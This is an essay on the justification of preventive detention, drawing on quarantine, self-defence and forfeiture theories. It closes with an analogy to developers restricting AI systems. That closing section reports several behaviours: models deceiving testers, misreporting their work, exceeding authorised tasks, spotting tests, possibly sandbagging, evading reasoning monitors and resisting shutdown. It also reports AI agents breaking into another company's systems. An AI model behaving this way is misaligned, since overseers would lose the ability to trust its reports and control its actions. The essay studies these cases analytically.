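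The risk of abuse is a good practical reason for caution, but it would shrink if independent researchers controlled the test. Hart's objection from free choice would remain even if every official were honest. How much it should count depends on the crime. If a forecast of shoplifting were certain to be right, the value of letting people make their own choices would still be a good reason not to confine anyone. But few people would let a murder victim die to give the killer a last chance to reconsider. Even then, the police might be able to warn the would-be killer or guard the victim, which would leave him some choice. The objection is therefore serious even if forecasts are never wrong, but a grave enough harm can outweigh it if nothing milder would work.

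### Does the presumption of innocence cover the future?

In Britain, the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 let the Home Secretary impose a control order on someone reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The order could restrict where he lived and worked, whom he met and when he left home, even though he had not been charged with a crime. Andrew Ashworth argued in 2006 that such measures threaten the presumption of innocence by evading it. A government that cannot prove a crime can instead pass a law letting it restrict the suspect by civil order.

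A possible response is that the presumption of innocence does not apply to forecasts. Göhlich (2018) argues in *Preventive Justice* that the presumption requires an accusation that is either true or false, such as that someone stole a painting. The accused counts as innocent until a judge finds the accusation proved. Nobody can prove or disprove in this way that someone is dangerous, because that is a claim about probability. Her example is the sexual risk order in English law. A court can impose one on a person who has committed no offence if he has done an "act of a sexual nature" that makes the order necessary to protect others.

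If the presumption of innocence does not apply to forecasts, a preventive order cannot breach it, so Göhlich's conclusion that "preventive justice" is a contradiction in terms does not follow. The person subject to the order loses the presumption's protection because the state has not accused him of anything, which was Ashworth's complaint. Göhlich is more persuasive about what happens when politicians stretch the principle. In 2007 Wolfgang Schäuble, then Germany's interior minister, asked whether it was right to let ten attacks happen rather than restrain one person who might not intend any. The traditional maxim is that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Schäuble replaced the ten escapes with ten attacks, which made protecting the innocent person seem absurd.

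Ferzan answers Ashworth by separating two claims made in the name of the presumption of innocence. One is that only a criminal trial may decide certain questions about wrongdoing. She rejects this as a general rule, since American regulators pursue securities fraud in civil cases and few people object. She thinks the claim is strongest once the state has begun a prosecution, because the state should then neither prejudge the verdict nor ignore an acquittal. On this view, pretrial detention raises a problem about the presumption of innocence, but a separate preventive system need not.

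The other claim is that preventive proceedings should have the same safeguards as criminal ones. Ferzan considers only the standard of proof, and most of her reasoning favours a lower standard than the criminal one:

- A wrongful conviction condemns someone for what he did not do. Mistaken prevention is a different and lesser wrong, because its purpose is protection, and "I wasn't going to" is a weaker complaint than "I didn't".
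- When a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender usually goes free as well. When the state restrains someone who had no criminal plan, there may be no real plotter for it to have missed.
- A mistaken acquittal may or may not lead to another crime. If the state wrongly fails to restrain someone who is planning an attack, the attack happens.

These points suggest a standard of clear and convincing evidence, as in ordinary civil commitment. Ferzan weighs them against the state's much greater resources, which Duff urged her to consider, and the tendency of frightened governments to overreact. She would advise a legislature to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but she calls this a borderline case and is not sure that morality requires that standard.

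Her view that mistaken prevention is the lesser wrong is plausible for the supervision she has in mind, which ends when the person gives up his plan, but much less plausible for confinement that may last until death. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases partly because a defendant could lose his liberty and his good name. A man in an SVP facility has lost both, possibly for longer than most convicts.

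What the state has to prove also matters. In Ferzan's system, it must show that someone has a criminal intention, has acted on it and plans to go through with it. These are facts about the present, so the criminal standard means much the same as it does at a trial. The same standard may achieve little when applied to a forecast. Kansas's SVP law, for example, requires strict proof only that a man is "likely" to offend. Meyerson observes that such weak requirements cancel much of the benefit of a strict standard of proof.

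### What the objections rule out and permit

The table applies the three objections to six restrictions. The column on error uses Meyerson's threshold, and the column on the presumption of innocence follows Ferzan.

| Restriction | Error | Free choice | Presumption of innocence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching everyone who enters a public meeting | Permits | Permits | Does not apply |
| A short quarantine after exposure to a deadly infection | Permits if the science is sound | Permits | Does not apply |
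| Hospital commitment of someone whose psychosis makes him violent | Permits only if grave harm is very likely and near | Permits | Does not apply |
| Jailing a defendant because he might commit other crimes before trial | Rules out at the rates bail instruments report | Rules out in nearly all cases | Rules out if the judge prejudges the charge |
| Holding a responsible man after his sentence because of his risk score | Rules out at the recorded rates | Rules out in nearly all cases | Does not apply |
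| Supervising someone after proof that he is preparing an attack | Permits | Permits | Permits, with proof beyond reasonable doubt |

On Ferzan's reading, the presumption of innocence does not protect the man held after his sentence, who may lose more of his life than anyone else in the table. His case against detention has to rest on the objections from error and free choice. Both are strong at the rates of reoffending that researchers have recorded. They would be weaker against detaining a man who was responsible for his actions, had no plan yet, and was almost certain to kill someone if released. *Danger* (2011), which Ferzan wrote with Larry Alexander, argues that the law has no coherent principles for people who are "responsible but dangerous", though it does for criminals and for people who are not responsible for their actions. No instrument now in use can reliably identify a man who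 is almost certain to kill, so a state that claimed the power to detain him would in practice use it on people whose risk was far lower.

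## Justifications from quarantine, self-defence and forfeiture

Weighing harms alone can justify a great deal of preventive detention. Corrado (1996), in *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey*, imagines ten people, six of whom will commit murder if they stay free, though nobody can tell which six. Detaining all ten would needlessly deprive four people of their liberty, while releasing all ten would lead to six deaths. By Kaplan's formula, detention is the less harmful choice unless a needless detention is more than one and a half times as bad as a killing.

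Suppose one of the ten is a man called Adam. He is sane, has never committed a crime and is not planning one, but as far as anyone can tell he has a 60% chance of killing someone within five years. No existing instrument could support such a figure for a man without a record, but his case is useful for testing justifications. As Corrado points out, a state that could detain people whenever it was useful would have little need to respect the limits on punishment. Most defenders of preventive detention therefore do not want to rely on weighing harms alone, and have looked for narrower principles.

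### Quarantine

Quarantine is a widely accepted form of confinement that involves no blame, which makes it an attractive model:

1. The state may confine a person with a dangerous infection, although she has done nothing wrong.
2. It may do so because she endangers other people and nothing milder would protect them.
3. Some people are just as dangerous because of the crimes they are likely to commit.
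4. If nothing milder would work, the state may therefore confine them too.

The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman argued in 1979 that detaining dangerous people who have committed no crime is no more objectionable in theory than quarantine. In *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (Schoeman, 1981), he suggested that officials could reassess detainees often and release them once they were no longer a threat. He thought a civil process would spare them the stigma of criminal detention. Because of the practical and legal problems, he did not recommend adopting the scheme.

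The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso draw the same comparison because they are sceptical about free will. They believe that nobody has the control over his actions needed to deserve punishment, so they need another reason for confining violent offenders. They rely on the right to defend oneself and others, which they think also justifies quarantine. Less dangerous diseases justify only milder precautions, so a minor offender might face nothing more than monitoring. In their view, the state must also care for the people it confines and try to rehabilitate them.

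Free will sceptics often say that the state may not punish someone without strong proof that he acted freely, and that no such proof exists. Corrado (2019) replies in *Criminal Quarantine and the Burden of Proof* that a state that replaced all punishment with quarantine would need equally strong proof that nobody ever acts freely, and he thinks the evidence for that is also too weak. This is a good objection to abolishing punishment, but it does not affect Schoeman's narrower argument, which does not depend on any view about free will.

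### How different is a disease?

Critics usually reply that preventive detention is worse than quarantine. Douglas (2019), in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, accepts that it may typically be worse, since that depends on how states use the two practices. He denies that it is always worse in some respect. He considers six proposed differences and answers most of them by finding a real quarantine with the same fault. (He discusses only offenders who have already served the punishment they deserve, so his conclusion does not directly cover Adam.)

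One possible difference is certainty, since a laboratory can test for an infection but not for a future murder. But health authorities also confine people who may merely have caught a disease. Douglas mentions people who live where a pandemic is spreading but have had no close contact with anyone infected. Confining any one of them probably achieves very little. If confining them is still acceptable, a high rate of false positives cannot by itself rule out confinement.

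People tolerate these false positives mainly because quarantine is short. Ten years of detention is about 260 times as long as a two-week quarantine, so a harmless person loses far more. A quarantine also usually ends when the patient recovers or the incubation period passes, while a detainee has to wait for officials to change their minds. Schoeman, quoted by Corrado, admitted that after a finding of dangerousness "there is little a person can then do to get himself reclassified".

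Quarantine can, however, last for decades. Mary Mallon, a New York cook who carried typhoid without feeling ill, spent about 26 years in isolation between 1907 and her death in 1938. The authorities released her in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking, then confined her again in 1915 when they found her cooking at a maternity hospital. By the time she died, the authorities knew of hundreds of other healthy carriers, nearly all of whom lived at home. Mallon's confinement closely resembled preventive detention, since she was dangerous mainly when she chose to cook. It is doubtful that the city treated her justly, because it could have supported her in other work.

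Some quarantines have been unjust. In 1900 San Francisco drew a plague quarantine boundary to enclose Chinese residents but leave out nearby white-owned businesses, and a federal court ended the quarantine. Douglas adds that officials sometimes hold uninfected people with infected ones, which can make a mistaken prediction come true. Diseases such as tuberculosis are also more common among disadvantaged people. The first premise of the argument is therefore true only of quarantines that are necessary, fair and reasonably safe.

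Schoeman was probably too hopeful about stigma. In *Allen v. Illinois* (1986), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that the label "sexually dangerous person" carries at least as much stigma as most criminal convictions, although Illinois called the proceedings civil. But Douglas points out that some diseases, most obviously HIV, carry a heavy moral stigma too.

A more promising difference is that a passenger with tuberculosis may infect others just by breathing, whereas Adam will kill only if he decides to. The usual conclusion is that detaining Adam would fail to respect him as someone who can choose. Douglas answers that the state puts barriers down the middle of main roads, much as it might to control animals, without disrespecting drivers. It might also check very rich people's taxes more closely because it expects more of them to cheat. Neither measure takes away anyone's liberty,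 but Douglas does not see why how heavily a measure burdens people should affect whether it is disrespectful. Even if he is right about that, the burden can affect whether the measure is wrong.

### A duty to stay away from people

Corrado thinks choice matters for another reason: it explains why a person with tuberculosis may have a duty to isolate herself when Adam has none. He is answering Morse and the philosopher Michael Davis, who tried to justify preventive detention as a form of punishment. Their argument is roughly this:

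1. Nobody may knowingly expose other people to a serious and unjustified risk.
2. A man who knows that he is very dangerous exposes people to such a risk by staying free.
3. If he refuses to enter a detention centre, the state may therefore punish him for reckless endangerment.

Morse's version covers only people with an earlier conviction for serious violence or an earlier commitment for dangerous behaviour. They must also know that they are extremely likely to cause serious harm in the immediate future.

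Corrado rejects the second premise. Someone who has taken a sedative puts others at risk as soon as he starts driving, because he may then be unable to prevent a crash. A person with tuberculosis may likewise be unable to avoid infecting people once she is among them. But Adam can avoid killing people by deciding not to kill them, so he has no duty to lock himself up. It would also be hard to prove that Adam was knowingly taking a risk, since he might sincerely believe that he would never hurt anyone.

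Corrado acknowledges that this reasoning has the odd consequence that the state could punish a woman for refusing to isolate when she might spread a disease by accident, but not a man who was likely to spread a less contagious one on purpose. Corrado's reply also works less well for someone who predictably loses control. If a man has attacked people every time he got drunk, he has a duty to stay sober well before he is tempted to hit anyone, but that duty would rarely require him to enter a detention centre.

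### Self-defence

Ferzan (2011), in *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, wants the state to be able to restrain dangerous but responsible people before they commit a crime, without stretching the criminal law to cover early preparation. She proposes a separate "liability to preventive interference", based on self-defence:

1. A person who culpably sets out to harm someone loses the right not to be stopped, as long as the force is necessary and proportionate.
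2. Someone who intends a serious crime and has begun to act on that intention has set out to harm someone, even if the attack is some way off.
3. The state may defend his potential victims.
4. The state may therefore restrain him, as far as necessary, until he gives up his plan.

Corrado defends a similar power, which he calls "punitive restraint". He considers it easier to justify than punishment, since a person is restrained because of what he himself is still trying to do, while a prisoner who is no longer dangerous may have to stay in prison to deter other people.

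The conduct required can be slight. The shop robber could become liable to restraint when he buys the imitation gun, before he is guilty of an attempt under any of the usual tests. The offence of preparing a mass killing that the British government proposed in 2025 and 2026 would also apply very early. But it would lead to a conviction and possibly a long sentence, whereas Ferzan's restraint would end once the person abandoned the plan.

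Someone defending himself normally has to wait until an attack is imminent, partly because until then he can call the police. The police have nobody else to call, which is a reason to let them act sooner. But they can also do things a victim can't, such as watch a would-be robber, warn the shop or order him to keep away from it. They would therefore seldom need to lock him up while there is still time to try milder measures and for him to change his mind.

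Most people whom states now detain preventively fall outside Ferzan's justification. Hendricks said he could not control his urges under stress, which is not a plan. Jay Davis, the impulsive 19-year-old who received an IPP, would have been liable only while he was threatening someone or preparing to. A man who gives up one plan must go free even if he is likely to form another. Someone whose psychosis makes him violent is not culpable, so the state would have to rely on ordinary commitment. Corrado also concedes "a certain grayness" in the idea of actively intending a crime. It is unclear, for example, how to treat a man who has bought a gun and resolved to shoot his former wife only if she remarries.

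### Forfeiture

Other writers justify detention by what a person has done in the past. Jean Floud and Warren Young, who wrote an influential British report on dangerous offenders in 1981, argued along these lines:

1. Everyone starts with a right to be presumed harmless, even if he more probably than not intends harm.
2. A person loses this right by committing a serious crime.
3. The state may detain someone who has lost the right beyond his normal sentence, if it proves that he is dangerous.
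4. The state may therefore detain dangerous offenders in this way, but not equally dangerous people who have committed no crime.

If a convicted man loses the presumption that he is harmless, as Floud and Young argue, that would explain why the state may treat him differently from an equally dangerous stranger. Mayson's parity principle challenges this difference in treatment for defendants awaiting trial. Corrado objects that Floud and Young give no reason for the presumption beyond the conclusion they want to reach. The presumption of innocence is about guilt, so only proof of guilt can defeat it, but a presumption of harmlessness is about the future, so strong evidence of danger ought to defeat it whether or not the person has a conviction.

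In 2011 the legal philosopher Alec Walen offered a better reason for requiring a crime. He argued that the state must normally presume that responsible adults will obey the law, but may withdraw this presumption as part of the punishment for a serious crime. The loss must be proportionate to the crime, though it could be permanent for the worst crimes. While it lasts, the state may detain the offender if he is dangerous. This avoids Corrado's objection, because a court needs proof of guilt before it can punish someone by withdrawing the presumption.

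Walen's argument also limits detention. Davis's most serious crime deserved 18 months, so a lifelong loss of status would have been far too severe. But even after a murder, two equally guilty men could lose the same status, and one might then spend twenty more years in confinement because of a high risk score. Walen can say that they received the same punishment, since both became liable to detention, though the man who stays in custody may reasonably feel that he was punished much more.

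Anthony Bottoms and Roger Brownsword criticised Floud and Young's report in the early 1980s and wanted more protection for offenders. Drawing on Ronald Dworkin's theory of rights, they argued that even a serious offender has a right to release when his normal sentence ends, which the state may override only when he presents a "vivid danger" to the rights of others. How vivid the danger is depends on how serious the harm would be, how soon and how often it is likely to happen, and how certain the prediction is.

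Their attention to timing is useful because a single percentage can hide when the harm is likely to happen. If Adam's 60% risk is spread evenly over five years, his chance of killing someone in the next month is about 1.5%. If the whole risk fell in the next week, the danger would be vivid by any reasonable standard.

### Preventive confinement as a separate system

If the state detains someone who has not lost any rights, it may owe him something in return. Corrado compares such detention to requisitioning property:

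1. The state may take something a person is entitled to if it needs it to prevent serious harm and compensates him fully.
2. Liberty is one of the things it may take in this way.
3. The state may therefore detain a dangerous person who has committed no crime, if this is necessary to prevent serious harm and he receives full compensation.

Corrado uses the example of a gun to show how this differs from self-defence. A woman who destroys a man's gun to stop him shooting her owes him nothing. If she instead breaks it while using it as a hammer to save her dam, she should pay, because he did nothing to cause the danger. Corrado thinks a dangerous person who has not begun a crime is more like the gun owner in the second case. He adds that having to pay would discourage the state from detaining people carelessly. But he left the idea undeveloped, and full compensation may be impossible, because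 money can replace a gun but not years spent in detention.

Corrado's later book *Presumed Dangerous* leaves less room for this kind of detention. As Law & Liberty describes it, the book pairs his principle about responsible people with a second one, which reserves preventive detention for people who are dangerous because they lack responsibility. Applied strictly, these principles would rule out detaining Adam, even with full compensation.

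Corrado's 2019 article gives a practical reason for caution. Under a system of fixed sentences for breaking existing laws, people can control their own lives because they can stay free by obeying the law. A state that looks only for danger has less reason to define crimes in advance. Corrado notes that Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union until 1958 and China until 1997 let courts punish conduct that no law prohibited if the courts thought it similar enough to a crime. Legislators can also stretch the idea of danger. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the continued commitment of a man found not guilty by reason of insanity after trying to steal a jacket, and held that dangerousness need not involve violence.

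Slobogin thinks a preventive system can have strict limits of its own. In *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* and later work, he would require:

- some conduct that shows the risk, as well as a prediction
- a level of risk that rises with the length and severity of the restriction
- the mildest measure that would work
- regular review, at which the state has to justify any further confinement.

Outside ordinary sentencing, he would allow confinement for danger alone only when the threat of punishment does not deter the person, such as someone willing to die in an attack. Proving that someone cannot be deterred may be as hard as proving serious difficulty in controlling behaviour. The rising level of risk required for detention is a better safeguard. As the evidence against a detainee aged, the state would find it harder to keep him confined unless it learned something new. Under the IPP, by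 contrast, the lack of new evidence usually kept a prisoner in prison.

The book chapter *Incapacitation of the Dangerous* adds to Robinson's case against disguised prevention by arguing that the unjust sentences such prevention produces damage the law's moral credibility and so make the law less effective at controlling crime. But Germany's experience before 2011 shows that a separate system of preventive detention may still treat people like prisoners unless courts can enforce better treatment.

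### The terms of confinement

The table compares what the four approaches imply for the person confined. Some entries follow from an approach's reasoning, though its defenders did not spell them out.

| Approach | Compensation | Conditions | Review | Milder measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Some defenders require it | As little harm as possible, with treatment | Frequent; release when the danger passes | Must come first |
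| Self-defence | None, because he brought the restraint on himself | Only as strict as necessary to stop the plan | Release when he gives up the plan | Must come first |
| Forfeiture | None | No harsher than prevention requires, once he has served his punishment | Release when the danger passes or he regains his status | Need a separate rule |
| Separate system | Full, in Corrado's 1996 proposal | Treatment, for Slobogin | Regular; the state must justify further confinement | Must come first |

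Douglas suggests that the usual expectations of quarantine (minimal harm, treatment and perhaps compensation) might also apply to preventive detention, though past crimes may make offenders liable to some extra burdens. Most preventive detention does not meet these expectations, so the general acceptance of quarantine does not justify treating people as England treated its IPP prisoners.

Corrado raises a related problem about detaining people after their sentences end. He lists three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true: justice limits punishment to what a person deserves, the state may detain someone after his sentence ends, and such detention is punishment. Defenders of such detention usually deny the third claim, but their denial becomes less believable the more the detention resembles prison.

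### May the state detain Adam?

The quarantine argument comes closest to allowing detention based on predicted dangerousness. Pereboom and Caruso considered someone who had not yet been violent but was highly likely to commit serious violence, and whom neither monitoring nor drugs would help. Corrado quotes their answer to whether their theory would allow his detention: "Perhaps it would." They added that virtually everyone would accept such detention under some conditions. Caruso has also rejected confining people solely because of a psychopathy diagnosis, since many of them may never be violent and liberty deserves significant weight. Adam's 60% risk is much stronger evidence than a diagnosis, but detaining everyone with that risk would still take liberty from the four in ten who would not have been violent.

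Self-defence gives the state no reason to restrain Adam until he begins to act on a plan. Floud and Young would presume him harmless although he will probably kill someone, and Walen would say he has done nothing to lose his status. Adam might meet Bottoms and Brownsword's test if he were likely to kill soon, but they designed it for convicted offenders. Corrado's 1996 proposal could allow detention with full compensation, but his later principles would forbid it. Slobogin would first require some risky conduct by Adam, and proof that the threat of punishment would not deter him.

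Refusing to detain people like Adam could therefore lead to up to six deaths for every ten of them. That risk is too high to do nothing. It would justify supervising Adam closely, with compensation because he has done nothing wrong. Confinement would be justified only for a short time, and only if supervision would fail and the killing was likely to happen soon.

The evidence behind the 60% figure also matters. Age, sex and a bad childhood could not bring the estimate for a man with no record anywhere near that high. Evidence strong enough to do so would probably include threats, weapons or visits to a victim's home. If that evidence showed that he had begun to carry out a plan, the state could restrain him on Ferzan's grounds, without claiming that it may detain people for a risk score alone.

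## Restricting AI systems on predicted misconduct

Ten years of detention would take ten years of Adam's life, even if the state treated him well. A computer program may lose much less, because its operators can stop it, store it and later restart it from the same point. Alexander and Simon (2026) build a legal argument on this difference in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They ask what American law would allow if an artificial intelligence (AI) system became a legal person and officials predicted that it would do serious harm.

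They are responding to the worry that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous one. They say the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, the historian Yuval Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark have all recently warned of this.

### Suspension and deletion

The argument concerns natural persons, such as human beings, whose basic rights the state cannot revoke. A corporation is also a legal person, but the state creates it and can dissolve it, so an AI with only corporate status would present no difficulty. Alexander and Simon suggest that, to count as a natural person, an AI might need the ability to reason, autonomy, a lasting identity, consciousness, a robust inclination to act morally and the ability to keep promises. They assume that such a system would have a right to continued existence, much like the human right to life.

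Suspension would not breach that right if it preserved the system's current state and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. It would restrict only the system's liberty. The law already restricts the liberty of unconvicted people through civil commitment, quarantine and pretrial detention, if the procedure is fair and nothing milder would work. Since a suspended system cannot hurt anyone, officials would rarely need to delete it, and deletion based on a prediction alone would be hard to justify.

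Alexander and Simon sketch a procedure in which a trusted monitoring AI without legal personhood would suspend a system as soon as it showed certain signs of risk. A board of humans and AI persons would then hold a hearing. Because the suspended system would be unconscious, an agent it had chosen in advance would usually speak for it. The board's decision could be appealed and would be reviewed regularly, and the government might have to justify each further period of suspension. Deletion would require a criminal trial for serious harm already done, with a higher standard of proof and the same legal limits as the death penalty.

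This largely answers the worry that lawyers would delay a shutdown, since the system would already be off before they got involved. The argument is hypothetical, though, because Alexander and Simon judge that today's language models do not qualify as persons, and they do not advocate building systems that would. They call their proposal a "Plan B" in case someone builds such a system anyway, and a ban may well be Plan A.

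Suspension may also harm an AI system more than they suggest. They compare it to dreamless sleep and hold that the system loses no future opportunities. But someone who slept for ten years without ageing would still wake to find his job gone and his friends older. A suspended AI person could likewise lose the chance to finish some projects or keep some promises.

Review would also be difficult because a suspended system can do nothing to show that it has become safer, whereas an IPP prisoner could at least try to take a course. The board could learn something new only from better tests or from retraining the system. Alexander and Simon treat retraining as the counterpart of compulsory psychiatric treatment and want courts to examine it very closely. They suggest that the government might have to consider new safety techniques at each review and show that none would solve the problem. Like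 Germany's rules, this would put pressure on the state. Without such pressure, a system might stay off for ever, which they accept would amount to deletion.

They expect the use of predictions to be the most controversial part of the scheme, but they take COMPAS, the SVP laws and no-fly lists as a strong sign that a fair system is possible. These precedents show only that the law has tolerated such predictions. *Loomis* itself barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison anyone, and the follow-up studies give little reason to trust SVP forecasts.

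Recognising an AI as a person would also require a prediction, because someone would have to judge whether its inclination to act morally was robust. Alexander and Simon say that a system nobody could make safe probably would not qualify, so the law would not stop its operators from switching it off. A government that wanted to delete a dangerous AI person could therefore claim that the system had never been a person, which would make the right to exist weakest for the systems most likely to need it.

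Alexander and Simon acknowledge that safety researchers are mainly concerned that a capable system might resist being switched off, whatever the law allows. They respond with the "off-switch game", a 2017 mathematical model in which a system's willingness to be switched off depends on how much it expects to lose. A promise to restart the system would reduce that loss, but only if the system believes the promise and its goals can wait. A restart on Monday would not help a system that cares only about something that has to happen by Friday.

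### Systems without rights

When a company holds back one of today's language models, it does not imprison a harmless person or deny him the chance to choose well. The objections from free choice and the presumption of innocence therefore do not apply, nor does the part of the objection from error that concerns a detainee's liberty. Weak evidence may justify delaying a product even if it could never justify detaining a person.

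Much of the procedure in the precedents also loses its purpose when applied to AI systems. *Addington* required clear and convincing evidence because a patient had so much to lose, and under the *Mathews* test, an AI system would have no private interest to weigh. Its developer could still demand a fair procedure to protect its own property and business if a government ordered the restriction. In the main cases of 2026, however, OpenAI restricted its own models, so it did not have to persuade a court.

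A false positive here means restricting a system that would have been safe, which mostly harms its users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra safety checks on its model GPT-6 Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted a similar problem with the next release, in November. The company had tightened the default limits again, which held back some legitimate research into software flaws and made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks. Such restrictions can reduce safety, for example if a hospital's staff miss a flaw in their own network because a model refused to help.

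Precautions burden the developer too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run monitored models. It also describes great cost and delay to research from new security requirements.

Kaplan's formula still applies to these decisions, but the harms being weighed are different. If releasing a dangerous system would be 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, a developer should hold back any system with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. That ratio is far easier to accept when a mistake means lost sales and inconvenience rather than someone's loss of freedom. A 1% threshold would still hold back many safe systems, and some customers might move to a less careful developer, which could leave the public no safer.

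### Capability and disposition

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra mainly because of what it could do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Broadly, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Uncertainty counted against the model, as it does against an IPP prisoner, but restricting software on that basis is much easier to defend than detaining a person.

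OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, though at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The rating resembles the ban on stun devices, which rests on what somebody might do with one. It does not estimate how likely Astra is to attack anything, so it is not a prediction of dangerousness in the legal sense. Much of the danger comes from human users, since a criminal could misuse a model that never broke a rule on its own.

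OpenAI also considers the risk that Astra might act without authorisation. The model's capability affects how much harm it could do, while its disposition affects how likely it is to do it. The potential harm can therefore rise while its likelihood falls. OpenAI put stricter limits on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned, meaning that it more reliably behaves as its developers intend. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

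OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model tended to behave. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work.

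Of the 2026 cases, this is the closest to restricting a person for a disposition they have not acted on, because OpenAI acted before the public could use the model. But the model had already shown the behaviour in tests, so OpenAI knew more about it than a court learns about a person from a risk score.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the model's underlying design and train it further for later versions. Such retraining is ordinary engineering for a product, but for an AI person it might raise harder questions than suspension, since it could change the person's values. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after dropping version 6.1.

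Outsiders cannot easily tell how high the bar was. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was also one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2's lapses may well have been milder or rarer, but Jain's remark includes no rate for comparison.

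### What tests can show

A developer can test a model many times in simulation to see how often it misbehaves, but a parole board cannot release the same prisoner repeatedly to see how often he reoffends. OpenAI reported that in one set of simulated tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried a forbidden shortcut in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These rates describe the tested models' own behavior, whereas a Static-99R score reflects what other men did.

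Copies of a model also start with the same weights and so share one disposition, whereas people with the same risk score may not be equally dangerous. (Copies may still behave differently if they have different tools or instructions, or if they influence each other.)

Even a perfect record in testing leaves some risk. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs. Its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 runs about one time in twenty. If customers then gave it a million similar tasks, it could misbehave in about 3,000 of them. A developer's mistake about a model also applies to every copy, so mistakes do not average out as they might across a prison population, where a board that misjudges one prisoner may be right about the next.

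A more serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in real use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, according to Infobae. Transformer reports that Apollo concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about alignment either way. thezvi expects the tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar test scores as a sign of losing ground.

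Prisoners can also behave well for a parole board, but officials have other evidence, such as years of reports from prison staff. Developers similarly monitor a model's written reasoning while it works, though OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade this monitoring, mostly in tests where staff had told it to try.

Bad test results are usually more informative than good ones. A model that deceives its testers has shown that it will deceive people in at least some conditions, while a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. Bad results can also mislead, if a model breaks a rule only because it has worked out that nothing real is at stake. Capability tests have a similar imbalance, because success proves that a model can do something, but a model that fails may be holding back on purpose. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that it "would likely be unable to catch" Astra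 doing this covertly. Developers can therefore find good evidence for restricting a model more easily than for releasing it.

Shelving a model, like detaining a person, makes it hard to find out whether the prediction of misconduct was wrong. A developer can reduce this problem by first releasing the model to a few selected users. Even a few users can give a model thousands of tasks, so the developer may learn far more than a state would from releasing a small sample of prisoners.

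### After the incidents of July 2026

OpenAI also imposed restrictions because of harm that had already happened. In July, during a security evaluation, a large group of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. For two weeks afterward, OpenAI paused one kind of training on the latest models it intended to release. It also strengthened the barriers around its research systems, expanded its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

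The pause covered some of Astra's training, although not as punishment, since Astra had no part in the break-in. A court could not detain a man for his brother's burglary, but OpenAI had a good reason to include Astra, because weaknesses in the company's research systems could have let other models cause similar harm.

An incident shows that harm is possible, but not how likely it is to recur. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) apply criminology to the AI incidents of 2026 and separate evidence that an agent did something from evidence about why. They have high confidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in, but Hugging Face, outside investigators and OpenAI each explained it differently. If the main cause was a badly secured test, better security may be enough to prevent a repeat, but if it was the model's disposition, the risk will remain wherever people use that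 model.

Their preferred remedies mostly change an agent's surroundings, for example by isolating it properly, monitoring it and stating clearly what it may do. Slobogin wants courts to consider milder measures like these before confining anyone.

Lemieux and Abouzeid also found almost no records of how many runs passed without trouble, so nobody can calculate a base rate from the incidents. One exception was a British government evaluation in which 10 of 122 runs included unapproved actions. The evaluators had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

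A developer can, however, recreate an incident with a different model or under different conditions to find out what caused it, which a court cannot do with a crime. Anthropic did this after its models had reached outside systems during security exercises. Newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of the repeated runs, compared with about 80% for one of the models in the original incidents. Adding signs that an attack was unauthorised made another model significantly less likely to carry it out.

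OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, once the company had tightened security and blocked internet access. OpenAI could meet those conditions within weeks because they concerned its own security measures. An IPP prisoner, by contrast, has to satisfy the Parole Board about his future conduct, which improvements to the prison's security cannot do for him.
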